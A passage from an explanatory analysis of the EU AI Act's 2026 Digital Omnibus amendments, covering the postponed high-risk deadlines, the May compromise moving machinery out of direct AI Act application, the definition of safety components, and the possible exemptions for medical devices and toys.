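The original rule was even stranger for AI in products. The high-risk rules for a factory robot would not start until August 2027, but Article 111(2) set a cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. A robot first sold in October 2026 would therefore have had to comply from August 2027, while an identical one first sold in June 2026 would have been exempt. The 2026 regulation replaced the fixed cut-off with the date on which the high-risk rules begin.

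### Systems for public authorities

Public authorities do not get the permanent exemption. If a public job centre bought the June program and the provider had designed it for such authorities, the job centre and the provider would both have had to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changed. A program first sold to job centres in September 2026 would have had to comply immediately.

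The Omnibus kept the 2030 deadline but delayed the start of the Annex III rules, which shortened the time between the two dates from four years to two years and eight months.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* wrongly gives public authorities until 31 December 2030. That deadline is in the preceding paragraph of the Act and applies to parts of certain large EU databases. In August 2026, the page still contained this mistake and the old cut-off date for existing systems, although it already listed the new dates for the high-risk rules. A job centre that relied on it could miss the real deadline by five months.

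### Who would have enforced the rules?

Some member states still had no authority to supervise AI systems, but an EU regulation binds companies directly, even in countries without such an authority. An authority set up in January 2027 could have acted against a program that was still on sale and still did not comply. National law would have partly determined whether it could also have penalised the company for breaches in autumn 2026, because member states write the detailed rules on penalties.

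A provider that sold its program in several countries could not have relied on slow enforcement in one of them, since an authority in another country could have examined the program on its own market. Article 110 also adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits. This would be more useful to people refused a bank loan than to job applicants, who are not normally consumers when they apply for work.

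In practice, authorities would probably have done very little enforcement in the first months. Few would have wanted their first case to concern duties that Parliament, the Council and the Commission all wanted to postpone, and for which there were no standards to measure a company against.

The Commission might have openly promised leniency. It had done something similar for general-purpose models, when it promised to treat companies that signed its code of practice as acting in good faith if they could not meet every commitment at once. But the Commission supervises those models itself, whereas national authorities supervise most Annex III systems. It could have asked those authorities to be patient, but it could not have ordered them to ignore the law, and its promise would not have bound the courts.

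### If the Omnibus had come a few weeks late

If the Omnibus had entered into force on 1 October 2026, the high-risk rules would have applied for 60 days and then stopped applying until December 2027. A CV-sorting program first sold on 1 September without a conformity assessment would have been illegal for a month. In October it would have become lawful and, under the new version of Article 111(2), exempt as long as its design stayed the same.

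Parliament and the Council could have backdated the new dates to 2 August. EU courts accept retroactive laws only in exceptional cases, when the law's purpose requires backdating and the law respects people's legitimate expectations. Backdating relief for companies is easier to justify than backdating a burden, but rejected applicants might have objected that the change took away rights they had in September.

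Without a backdating clause, an authority could in theory have fined the provider for breaches in September. The provider would probably have invoked the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles offenders to a lighter penalty if one is introduced after the offence. It is uncertain whether that principle covers every fine under the AI Act, or whether moving a start date counts as a lighter penalty. A fine would have been unlikely, but a careful company would still have hesitated to launch a product in those weeks.

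Companies that obeyed the law would have been worst off. A provider that postponed its launch from August to October to finish its tests would have lost two months of sales to a competitor that risked launching with its tests unfinished. Van Sparrentak told Reuters, as IAPP reported, that companies that "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos", which would have been true for this period.

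### How late could a deal come?

The latest date for a deal, about 13 May, is based on how long each later step took in 2026. The table works back from 2 August at the same pace. The dates of the two votes come from the text published by the Council of the EU (2026).

| Step | Time it took in 2026 | Latest date at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 3 days after publication | 2 August |
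| Publication in the Official Journal | 16 days after signature | 30 July |
| Signature by the two presidents | 9 days after the Council's approval | 14 July |
| Approval by the Council | 13 days after Parliament's vote | 5 July |
| Vote in Parliament, after legal and linguistic revision | 40 days after the deal | 22 June |
| Deal between the negotiators | | 13 May |

With the usual twenty days between publication and entry into force, the Official Journal would have had to publish the law by 13 July.

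The failed session on 28 April therefore left fifteen days. The time was slightly shorter in practice because Parliament votes only during plenary sessions, and 22 June fell between the June session and the one in early July. To make the June session, the lawyers and translators would have needed the text by about 9 May or had to work faster.

In an emergency the institutions could have gone faster. The "stop-the-clock" directive on sustainability reporting took thirteen days from Parliament's vote to publication in 2025, although it was far shorter than the Omnibus. If Parliament had voted on 7 July, there would have been about three weeks for the Council to adopt the law and for the Official Journal to publish it. If revising and translating the text took four weeks, the negotiators could perhaps have reached a deal as late as 9 June. After that, the full Omnibus would almost certainly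 have come too late, and only a separate law on the dates could still have helped.

### What advisers told companies

Most published advice after the failed session was to plan for August. Oliver Belitz of Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law, advised companies to treat any relief from the Omnibus as a bonus and said those that had paused their preparations in late 2025 should restart immediately. He thought starting from zero was "no longer realistic" before August.

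Angene (2026) gave employers the same advice on 29 April in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, published by the law firm DLA Piper. Angene pointed out that the high-risk rules cover much more than recruitment, including software that evaluates performance, allocates tasks, monitors workers or helps decide on promotions and dismissals. Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the answer "complicated". She still expected some agreement on the delay, but wrote that the old date still applied for now and that companies should work on the parts of the Act the Omnibus did not change.

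According to iubenda's *AI Omnibus trilogue collapses*, an IAPP analysis described four possible outcomes: a narrow deal in May, a broader one under the Irish presidency from July, a technical workaround, or no agreement. Schawinski's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) gave rough probabilities for a similar list.

| Schawinski's scenario | Probability | Would the delay have come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| A deal in May | About 50% | Yes |
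| A deal between July and September, under the next presidency | About 25% | No |
| A separate law for AI in products, with the rest of the Omnibus passing first | About 15% | Possibly |
| No deal before 2 August | About 10% | No |

On these numbers, the chance of missing August was between 35% and 50%. The estimates are guesses, and Schawinski's company sells help with AI compliance, so it benefits when companies take the deadline seriously. He also wrongly named Lithuania instead of Ireland as the next presidency. But he described the first scenario well, as a compromise in which some products stay in Section A and others move to Section B.

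Schawinski and Angene both expected the next session on 13 May. At the pace the institutions later worked, that would have been the last day to reach a deal in time. Holding the session on 6 May instead gave the negotiators a week to spare.

None of these five articles mentions Article 111(2). This was a serious omission for employers using an unchanged program bought in 2025, because they would probably have had no high-risk duties in August. The advice made more sense for companies about to launch a new system or redesign an old one.

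### Prepare or wait?

Much of the work would have been useful whatever happened. Schawinski recommended first listing all the company's AI systems, comparing the high-risk ones with Articles 9 to 15, and then preparing the documents for registration. A provider that finds out in May that its program treats older applicants unfairly can fix the problem immediately, and it will need most of the documentation by December 2027 anyway. The work most likely to be wasted was detailed testing by a method that the later standards might not accept.

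Suppose a company planning a September launch would have to spend €100,000 on preparing, of which €30,000 would be wasted if the delay came in time. If the chance of a timely delay is 65%, the expected waste is €19,500. If the company waits instead, there is a 35% chance that it has to postpone its launch, so waiting is cheaper only if the postponement would cost less than about €56,000 (€19,500 divided by 0.35). This ignores the benefit of spending the other €70,000 later, but for a product with significant sales, preparing was the better choice.

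A provider with an established AI system and no plans to redesign it could reasonably have waited, as long as it kept proof of when it first sold the system. A company with a new biometric system might have found no notified body to assess it. In that case, its realistic choices would have been to launch before August or wait for the Omnibus.

The deal of 7 May made waiting much safer, but the old date remained law until late July. Even after the deal, Roccia doubted in *A view from Brussels* that companies had certainty. Angene added a note to an article about each stage of the adoption as it happened, but in August the summary at the top still included advice to employers to prepare for 2 August 2026, one line above the news that the Omnibus was in force.

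## How was the dispute over machinery settled in May?

The negotiators met again on the evening of 6 May and reached a deal early the next morning, shortly after 4 a.m. according to Table.Media. Most reports say the talks lasted nine hours, though Newman (2026) reports about ten in *AI developers, users see EU agreement on AI Act changes*. The compromise moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B and left the other eleven product laws in Section A. The Commission now has to write AI requirements into machinery law itself. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for AI in other products.

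### Who gave way

On 22 April nearly all the ambassadors opposed moving even some of the laws. They discussed the bill again on 6 May, the day the trilogue began. The Council of the EU's minutes record a revised mandate for a critical medicines law on the same agenda, but for this bill they record only that the ambassadors "prepared" the session. So it is unclear whether the ambassadors formally allowed Cyprus to concede on machinery or just let it know that they would accept the result.

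*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) has the fullest explanation of what happened in between. In Caroli's account, supporters of the exemption used the week to win over more governments, above all France and Italy. Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission directly, over the objections of his Social Democratic coalition partner. Caroli names no source for this, but the voting rules make it plausible. Without both France and Italy, Germany could hardly have outvoted the seven governments that Agence Europe listed as opponents on 5 May. Some of the seven may also have objected much less to an exemption for machinery alone than to one for all twelve laws.

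Caroli also reports that the Commission was firmly opposed at first and then began to soften. Otherwise the Council would have needed unanimity.

Parliament gave up eleven of the twelve transfers it had asked for. Kokalari called the dispute "a major battle" and complained that the Council had accepted only machinery, according to Agence Europe.

According to Caroli, the left in Parliament concentrated on getting the nudifier ban and let the right have its clause on products, betting that the Commission and the governments would reject that clause. This would help explain why so many members who disliked the exemption voted for the mandate in March. The bet mostly worked, although Caroli thinks it nearly failed in the last week.

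### What the Commission must write into machinery law

Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, only a few parts of the AI Act still apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, such as the software in a robot arm. They are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real conditions, and the closing Articles 102 to 112. None of them sets out how manufacturers must make that software safe.

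The Commission "shall adopt" those rules as delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the safety requirements for machines. (This is a different Annex III from the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.) The new requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the following provisions.

| AI Act provision | Subject | What it could mean for the camera that stops the robot arm |
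|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | The training images must include people who crouch |
| Article 17 | Quality management | The manufacturer needs written procedures for collecting data and testing the software |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatic logs | The manufacturer must keep the logs it controls |
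| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | It must collect data on how often installed cameras miss someone |
| Article 73 | Serious incidents | It must tell the authorities if a worker is badly hurt and the software probably contributed |

The Commission must also ensure a level of protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act.

This is much firmer than the arrangement for cars, which has no deadline. The list is longer than the one in Parliament's March text, which covered only Articles 8 to 15. But Parliament's clause would have taken effect automatically, whereas under the final law the Commission has to act first.

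Manufacturers will also need standards for the new requirements, but nobody has written any for AI in machinery yet. The regulation therefore lets them use those written for the AI Act. If a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard or common specification under that Act, authorities must presume that it meets the matching requirements in machinery law. For instance, EN 18286, the first AI Act standard, could help the robot's manufacturer with the rules on quality management.

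This option ends when the Commission cites standards, or adopts common specifications, for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. The wording is unclear about what happens if the first machinery standard covers only one subject, such as logging. A strict reader could conclude that the borrowed presumption then ends for every subject, but ending it only for logging would make more sense.

The presumption of compliance has little practical effect until the delegated acts add requirements for it to cover. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

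### Does a gap in protection remain?

The move makes little difference until August 2028, because AI in toys and lifts does not have to meet the high-risk requirements before then either. After that, a lot depends on whether the Commission is on time.

Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the requirements by the beginning of April 2028, and manufacturers would want to see them long before that. According to the recitals, the deadline is meant partly to avoid "a legal gap", but the regulation has no fallback if the Commission misses it. In that case, a toymaker would have to follow the AI Act's rules on training data from August 2028, while a manufacturer of industrial robots would have to follow only the existing machinery rules.

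A government or Parliament could then take the Commission to court for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission adopted the criteria only in 2017, so a court victory would probably come too late to prevent a gap. However, the Commission formally complained in June about two other deadlines in the regulation but not this one, so it presumably thinks it can meet this deadline.

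Some differences would remain even if the Commission delivered on time. The list of provisions to reflect leaves out Article 26, which sets out the duties of businesses that use the AI. Suppose the robot arm injures a worker, and its logs are stored on a computer in the furniture factory. Article 19 requires the manufacturer to keep logs only if they are under its control. Article 26 would have required the factory to keep them for at least six months and to tell the manufacturer about the accident. Without it, the factory might delete the logs sooner, and the manufacturer might not hear of an accident it is supposed to report. The manufacturer can address this in its sales contracts, and national workplace law may require the factory to report the injury, but both are less dependable than a common rule.

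Article 25 is missing from the list too. It obliges companies that supply AI models or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. A small robot manufacturer that buys its vision software from a large technology company could have used this rule to learn what the training images showed. Now it has to negotiate for that information. (If the vision software is sold separately as a safety component, its maker has duties of its own under machinery law.)

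The AI Act's fines no longer apply either. Under the Machinery Regulation, each member state sets its own penalties, so the same fault could cost much more in one country than in another.

It may also be difficult to fit everything on the list into the annex. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers how manufacturers design and build machines. Data quality and human oversight fit easily, but reporting an accident two years after the sale is a company duty that has little to do with the machine's design. The Commission will have to phrase such duties as safety requirements, and a manufacturer could challenge the result.

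### Where the move is less generous to manufacturers

Manufacturers of machinery may be worse off in a few respects than if machinery had stayed in Section A. The clearest example is robot models already on sale. Article 111(2) exempts existing models only from the AI Act, but the requirements for robots will be in machinery law, which applies according to when each individual machine reaches the market. A robot sold in October 2028 would probably have to meet the new requirements even if the manufacturer had launched the same model in June. The Commission could solve this problem with a transition period in the delegated acts.

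The rules on testing also differ between the two sections. The Omnibus allows manufacturers of Section A products to test high-risk AI in real conditions before they sell it, under Article 60 of the AI Act. For Section B products, Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. A robot manufacturer in a country without a framework cannot use Article 60a, while a lift manufacturer there can test under Article 60.

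The move also does not change the rules for AI that is high-risk because of its use. If the furniture factory buys software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour, the software falls under the employment entry in Annex III of the AI Act. It must meet all the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027, even if it works with robots.

### What counts as a safety component now?

Although machinery has left Section A, the classification rule in Article 6(1) still determines which AI in machines will have to meet the Commission's new requirements. Manufacturers therefore still need to know what a "safety component" is. The Omnibus changed the definition in Article 3(14) and added three paragraphs to Article 6. Together they work like this:

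1. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
2. AI does not count if it is used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
3. AI counts after all if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

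Under the last paragraph added to Article 6, a product's AI is not high-risk if the product needs an outside check only because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody.

The third rule limits the second so much that the new definition is only slightly narrower than the old one.

| Function | Is safety its purpose? | Would a failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
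| Software that stops a robot arm when someone comes close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that changes the order of jobs on a fully enclosed packaging line to raise output | No | No | No |
| Software that moves the arms of a garage's car lift into position so that the mechanic doesn't have to | No | Yes, because the car could fall | Yes |

A collision-avoidance camera on a robot arm is clearly a safety component, since its whole purpose is to prevent injuries. Parliament did not get its narrower test, so the camera counts as a safety component even if a fence already makes the arm safe enough.

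Whether performance-optimisation software counts as a safety component depends on what else it controls. On an enclosed packaging line, a bad decision reduces the company's output. If similar software also sets the speed of a robot arm that works next to people, a fault could injure someone, so the software becomes a safety component. The manufacturer can avoid this classification by adding a separate speed limiter that the AI cannot override, so the law would encourage a safer design.

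**The car lift** is the kind of case the third rule was written for. The manufacturer would rightly call the positioning software a convenience feature, but a car that slips off a badly placed arm can kill the mechanic. Machinery law always requires an outside check for such lifts, so the software is also high-risk.

That second condition excludes many other convenience features. A workbench that automatically adjusts to a worker's height could crush a hand if its software failed, which would make the software a safety component. But ordinary workbenches are not among the machines that need an outside check, so the software would not normally be high-risk. For machinery, the list of machines that need such checks may therefore keep more AI out of the high-risk category than the new definition does.

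Two details remain uncertain. First, the definition refers to the safety of people "or property", but the third rule mentions only "health and safety". A program that could ruin an expensive machine but could not hurt anyone meets the definition, yet it seems to be excluded as performance optimisation and may not benefit from the exception to that exclusion. Second, Article 2(2) states that only Article 6(1) applies to Section B products and does not mention the new paragraphs. A court would very probably apply them anyway, since they explain how to read Article 6(1), but the drafters could have avoided the question by adding them to Article 2(2).

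### What became of the demands of April

Apart from machinery, the final law is close to the package that Cyprus had offered on 28 April.

| Point | On 28 April | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Product laws moved to Section B | Parliament wanted twelve, the Council none | One |
| Definition of "safety component" | Council offered to exclude harmless functions | Included |
| Outside checks only for radio interference and similar risks | Council offered that AI in such products would not be high-risk | Included |
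| "Bridge" standards for products under both laws | Offered by the Council | The Commission must request them |
| Guidelines on combining procedures, by 1 August 2027 | Offered by the Council | Included |
| Manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure | Offered by the Council | Included |
| Permission to ignore risks that the AI obviously does not pose | Offered by the Council | Missing |
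| Limits on AI Act duties where a Section A law protects people equally well | Offered without a deadline | Included, with a deadline |

The final law omits one of Cyprus's offers, a change to Article 9 on risk management. A lift manufacturer therefore has no express permission to skip assessing, for example, how its software affects freedom of expression. A sensible authority is unlikely to insist on a detailed assessment of that, but the industry received less on this point than it had been promised in April.

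Parliament got only one law out of twelve moved, but the result was better than it looks because machinery matters most to the German manufacturers who had campaigned for the exemption. The Council had refused to move any law, so both sides had to give up a principle.

The choice of machinery is harder to justify on the evidence. Medical devices had the stronger case but stayed in Section A, although the Commission had proposed in December to move them. Parliament and the Council may have left devices to that separate proposal, which is still pending. But political pressure is the more obvious explanation, since Merz had spoken of industrial AI and no country of comparable size was campaigning for device manufacturers. Kokalari may be right that companies in many countries had complained, but without Germany the complaints probably would not have persuaded the Council.

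### How each side described the deal

Many news reports said that machinery was out of the AI Act. Foo wrote for Reuters that the negotiators had agreed to exclude it because sectoral rules already covered it, "ceding to pressure from businesses". Vaid (2026), in *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules*, reported for Deutsche Welle that machinery would only have to comply with the safety rules that already applied to it. This leaves out the deal's most important condition, that the Commission must add new AI requirements by August 2028.

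Foo also reports that critics saw Europe caving in to Big Tech. They may be right about the postponement, but the clause on machinery mainly helps companies that build robots and machine tools. CCIA Europe, the association of large technology companies, called the deal a "missed opportunity" and the delay the "bare minimum", according to Bracy in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

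On 7 May DIGITALEUROPE announced "a major win for Europe's manufacturers", who would no longer face a double conformity assessment. It claimed that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in its first year. Both claims are weak. Manufacturers could already combine the two assessments. The €600,000 is an earlier estimate by the association, and it covers work such as documenting data and managing quality, which the Commission must now require under machinery law. A robot manufacturer will save something because it can deal with one law and one set of authorities, but how much depends on delegated acts that do not exist yet.

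The consumer organisation BEUC took the opposite view. Its director general, Agustin Reyna, told IAPP that the Omnibus removed "critical AI systems from the rules" and created dangerous loopholes. According to Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, BEUC objected to the machinery clause because it feared that machines whose failure could injure people would escape AI supervision. This affects consumers directly because machinery law also covers products such as robotic lawnmowers. BEUC is right that the AI Act's fines and its rules for users are gone. But it overstates the change if the Commission does what the law requires, because high-risk AI in machines would then still have to meet comparable requirements. BEUC also worries that the Commission could use delegated acts to weaken protection, but this mainly concerns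 the eleven laws still in Section A.

The Greens, who had spoken of a "German EPP coup" a week earlier, now emphasised the nudifier ban. Kim van Sparrentak told Reuters that it put "a clear end to this kind of violence". This fits Caroli's account of what the left had cared about most. On the EPP side, Kai Zenner, who runs Axel Voss's office, told IAPP that the deal "largely" removed machinery from the Act's scope, a more accurate description than most headlines gave. Zenner considered the changes positive but minor and thought EU digital law still needed a major overhaul.

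In June, the European Parliament summed up the clause as "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety". This is roughly right for safety, but some AI in a factory, such as the software that assigns tasks, can still fall under both laws for different reasons. The Council's press release of 29 June, which EEAS republished, is more precise about machinery. It describes an exemption from "direct applicability" and mentions the Commission's power to add requirements, but not that the Commission must use it.

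In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the European Commission promised that the AI Act would become easier for businesses while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. For machinery, that promise depends on the Commission's future delegated acts, so nobody can check it until they are published. Caroli's verdict was "reasonably balanced, all things considered". That seems fair based on the text, though the balance could still tip towards industry if the Commission is late or writes weak requirements.

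### From the deal to the Official Journal

The negotiators still had to turn their deal into a finished text. In a working version from the evening of 8 May, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the title still named only two laws to be amended, the AI Act and the regulation on civil aviation. The final title added the Machinery Regulation. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

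| Date in 2026 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors | Approved |
| 2 June | Parliament's two committees | 93 for, 4 against, 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | Full Parliament | 423 for, 57 against, 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | Council | Adopted |
| 8 July | Signature in Strasbourg | |
| 24 July | Publication in the Official Journal | |
| 27 July | Entry into force | Six days before the old deadline |

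Germany intended to vote for the deal in the ambassadors' committee. On 13 May Table.Media cited government sources who said that Germany would approve it, although they had hoped for more. They may have been thinking of other industrial products, since Markus Richter's proposal in April was not limited to machinery.

Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light from European Parliament’s competent committees* (2026) reports a committee vote that suggested an easy passage. In the full Parliament two weeks later, support was 146 votes lower than for the mandate in March, and abstentions had risen from 23 to 174. Only 57 members voted against the law, which would keep the high-risk rules from starting in August. The totals do not show why support fell. Some members may have found the exemption too small and others may have disliked it altogether, and both groups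 could abstain without risking the postponement.

The Council of the European Union's note for the final vote includes a statement from only one government, Belgium. The statement does not mention machinery, the subject that had stopped the talks eight weeks earlier.

Cyprus had negotiated the deal, but its presidency ended on 30 June. T. Byrne signed the law for the Council on 8 July under the new Irish presidency, alongside Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

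## Could medical devices, toys and other products still be exempted?

The May deal left eleven product laws in Section A, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in these products. Manufacturers could still be exempted from some of those requirements in two ways. The Commission can limit individual duties where a product law already protects people equally well. Parliament and the Council can also move a whole law to Section B, as they did with machinery, and a bill to do this for medical devices is already before them.

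### How the Commission can limit a duty

The European Union's 2026 regulation added Article 2(13) to the AI Act. To relieve the manufacturer of a tumour-detection program of a duty, the Commission would go through these steps:

1. Choose a duty in Articles 9 to 15 (the requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity) or Articles 17 to 25 (mostly duties of providers, importers and distributors).
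2. Find the matching rules in the Section A law, here the Medical Devices Regulation, and check that they protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does.
3. Check that limiting the duty would not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides.
4. Adopt a delegated act that names the AI systems and duties concerned and sets the conditions and extent of the relief.

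The Commission must adopt such acts by 2 August 2027, but the article does not specify how much relief they should give. Sixteen articles and eleven laws make 176 possible comparisons. Many should be short, because a law that never mentions AI contains little that can be compared with a rule on training data.

No act the Commission adopts could limit Article 26, so a hospital that uses the program would still have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The Commission also has no power over the manufacturer's duties to monitor the program after the sale and to report serious incidents.

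If the Commission is late, manufacturers of medical devices and toys will have to meet all the AI Act's duties from August 2028. An act adopted on the last permitted day could still help them. But Parliament and the Council have up to six months to object, so it might not enter into force until February 2028, only half a year before the rules apply.

### Testing it on a tumour-detection program

Article 9 on risk management is a good candidate for relief, because Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation already requires a similar process.

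| What Article 9 requires | Does device law require it? | Could the Commission limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reducing foreseeable risks to health and safety throughout the program's life | Yes | Probably |
| Considering foreseeable misuse, such as running the program on the wrong type of scan | Yes | Probably |
| Updating the analysis with data collected after the sale | Yes | Probably |
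| Testing against measures and thresholds set in advance | It requires validation of the software, but not in these terms | Perhaps in part |
| Considering effects on children and other vulnerable groups | Partly, through clinical evaluation | Perhaps in part |
| Finding risks to fundamental rights, such as worse results for one ethnic group | Not explicitly | Probably not |

Partial relief therefore seems the most likely result. The article allows this because it permits limits "to the extent that" the product law is equivalent. With partial relief, the manufacturer would not have to prove paragraph by paragraph that its combined risk management process satisfies Article 9.

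Relief from Article 10 is much harder to justify, because device law does not require the training scans to represent the patients on whom doctors will use the program. The manufacturer could reply that device law requires a clinical evaluation, and that patients are just as safe if it shows that the program works equally well for all of them.

### What does "equivalent" mean?

The text partly supports the manufacturer's reply. Article 2(13) compares levels of protection, not wording, and it refers to "requirements or obligations" in the plural, so several device rules together could match one AI Act duty. But device law does not expressly require the manufacturer to break down its results by skin colour or age.

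The Commission might try to solve this by limiting Article 10 on condition that manufacturers report their results by group. That would be sensible, but the article's test depends on what the product law itself lays down, so a condition that the Commission adds in its own act may not count.

A manufacturer might also argue, less convincingly, that the word "or" in "health, safety or fundamental rights" means a law that protects health equally well is enough, even if it ignores discrimination. But that law must be compared with the AI Act duty in question, and Article 9 covers all three. The argument also conflicts with the rule that overall protection must not fall.

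The recitals support arguments both for and against relief. According to recital 5, product laws can sometimes protect people as well as the AI Act does. Recital 37 states that the Act complements those laws "without duplicating them", which opponents of any relief will surely quote. However, recital 37 is about risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the system. The two recitals are compatible if the Commission relaxes general duties, such as keeping documents and managing quality, and leaves the AI-specific ones alone. It would have to make exceptions even among the general duties, because Article 17 on quality management, for example, requires data-handling procedures that a device manufacturer's existing quality system may not contain.

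### Who can object?

Either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also take away the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Otherwise, the power lasts for five years from 27 July 2026 and then renews automatically.

Blocking an act is difficult, though. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 votes, and abstentions do not count towards that total. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Its threshold is 20 governments because it would not be voting on a Commission proposal.

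This weakens the governments that resisted the exemption in spring. The seven that Agence Europe named as opponents on 5 May were a serious obstacle to changing the AI Act because the amendment needed a qualified majority in favour. To block a delegated act, they would need thirteen more governments to join them. BEUC's worry about these acts therefore had some basis. A government could still ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul an act that relied on a product law without equivalent rules.

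### Help for manufacturers that stay in Section A

The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the AI Act's risk management, quality management and paperwork with those of a product law. That is one day before its deadline for the delegated acts. If different teams prepare the guidelines and the acts, manufacturers may get advice on combining duties that the Commission is about to limit.

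The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for the "bridge" standards that three governments had proposed. The manufacturer of the tumour program could then follow one document for both laws. According to the recitals, the bridge standards should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal. In late October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only AI Act standard cited there, so quality management is the natural place to start.

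Legislators settled one case of equivalence themselves. A connected toy that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This does not help manufacturers of medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover their products.

Finding a notified body may become easier. *AI Act und MDR/IVDR*, published in September 2025 by the German electrical industry association ZVEI, noted that notified bodies for medical devices would need a further designation with the health ministry. Under the new rules, a body can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both the AI Act and the product law, but only if the product law provides for this. A body that works under several Section A laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and its designation then covers all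 of them.

The designation will also specify what kinds of AI the body may assess. To assess the tumour program, the body would need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video.

In the meantime, existing notified bodies may assess the AI in products they already handle, if an authority has checked their independence and expertise. According to the recitals, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the rules for these products begin. If so, it would help only manufacturers who want an early assessment. The article, however, only requires the bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

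### Does a toy with AI need an outside check?

A toymaker does not need a notified body just because its toy contains a high-risk AI system. Article 43(3) now states this expressly, and Recital 20 repeats it. If toy law lets the manufacturer assess the toy itself by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so when the toy contains such a system.

However, the same paragraph still allows self-assessment only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements. If those are not ready in August 2028, the two rules conflict. A toymaker could argue that the AI alone cannot force it to hire a notified body, while an authority could reply that self-assessment is allowed "only if" the standards exist. The authority would probably win, since the rule it relies on covers this exact situation.

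The 2026 regulation also makes the provider's quality management system part of the assessment and refers to provisions in Annex VII that describe checks by a notified body. It does not explain how those provisions would work for a toymaker that assesses its own products.

For AI that is high-risk by both routes, such as emergency triage software, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

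### The Commission's plan to move medical devices

On 16 December 2025, less than a month after the Omnibus, the Commission proposed a broad reform of the EU's two laws on medical devices. In the explanatory memorandum, it stressed the sector's importance for competitiveness as well as for public health. One article of the bill would move both laws from Section A to Section B.

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) reproduces the clauses that would replace the AI Act's direct rules. They would let the Commission use delegated acts to adapt the safety requirements for devices or add requirements for new technologies. When writing rules on devices with high-risk AI, the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements for such systems "into account".

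This is the weak formula that already applies to cars. The bill predates the deal on machinery, for which Parliament and the Council demanded much more.

| | Devices stay in Section A | Devices move as the Commission proposed | Machinery under the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in Articles 8 to 15 | Apply directly, except where the Commission limits them | The Commission takes them into account when it writes device rules | The Commission must write the relevant ones into machinery law |
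| Deadline for the Commission | 2 August 2027 | None in the proposed clauses | Rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| If the Commission does nothing | All the AI Act's duties apply from August 2028 | Only the existing device rules apply | Only the existing machinery rules apply |
| Duties of the hospital or factory under Article 26 | Yes | No | No |

### What doctors, insurers and manufacturers want

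The Bundesärztekammer supports the reform's general aims but wants Parliament and the Council to drop the move to Section B. It mainly objects that device law has no concept of a "deployer", so the duties of hospitals and practices would disappear. A radiologist must be able to ignore or override the tumour program, and the association thinks a rule this important belongs in the law itself, not just in delegated acts. It also rejects the phrase "take into account" because it would let the Commission lower the requirements.

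These objections are mostly sound, although the gap for hospitals may be smaller in some countries than the association suggests. Germany, for example, has its own regulation for those who operate medical devices, but legislators did not write it with AI in mind.

If legislators insist on the move, the Bundesärztekammer asks them to require the Commission to adopt the AI Act's requirements in full, including human oversight and the deployer's duties. It also asks that the move not take effect before the new device rules do, because otherwise patients could go months or years without the protection of either set of AI rules.

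The association also points out that the same bill would make compensation harder to get. It would no longer require manufacturers to make provision for damages claims, and it would remove the joint liability of a foreign manufacturer's EU representative. If a program from outside the EU missed a tumour, the patient might be unable to sue anyone successfully. The Bundesärztekammer argues that any loosening of checks before sale should come with stricter liability.

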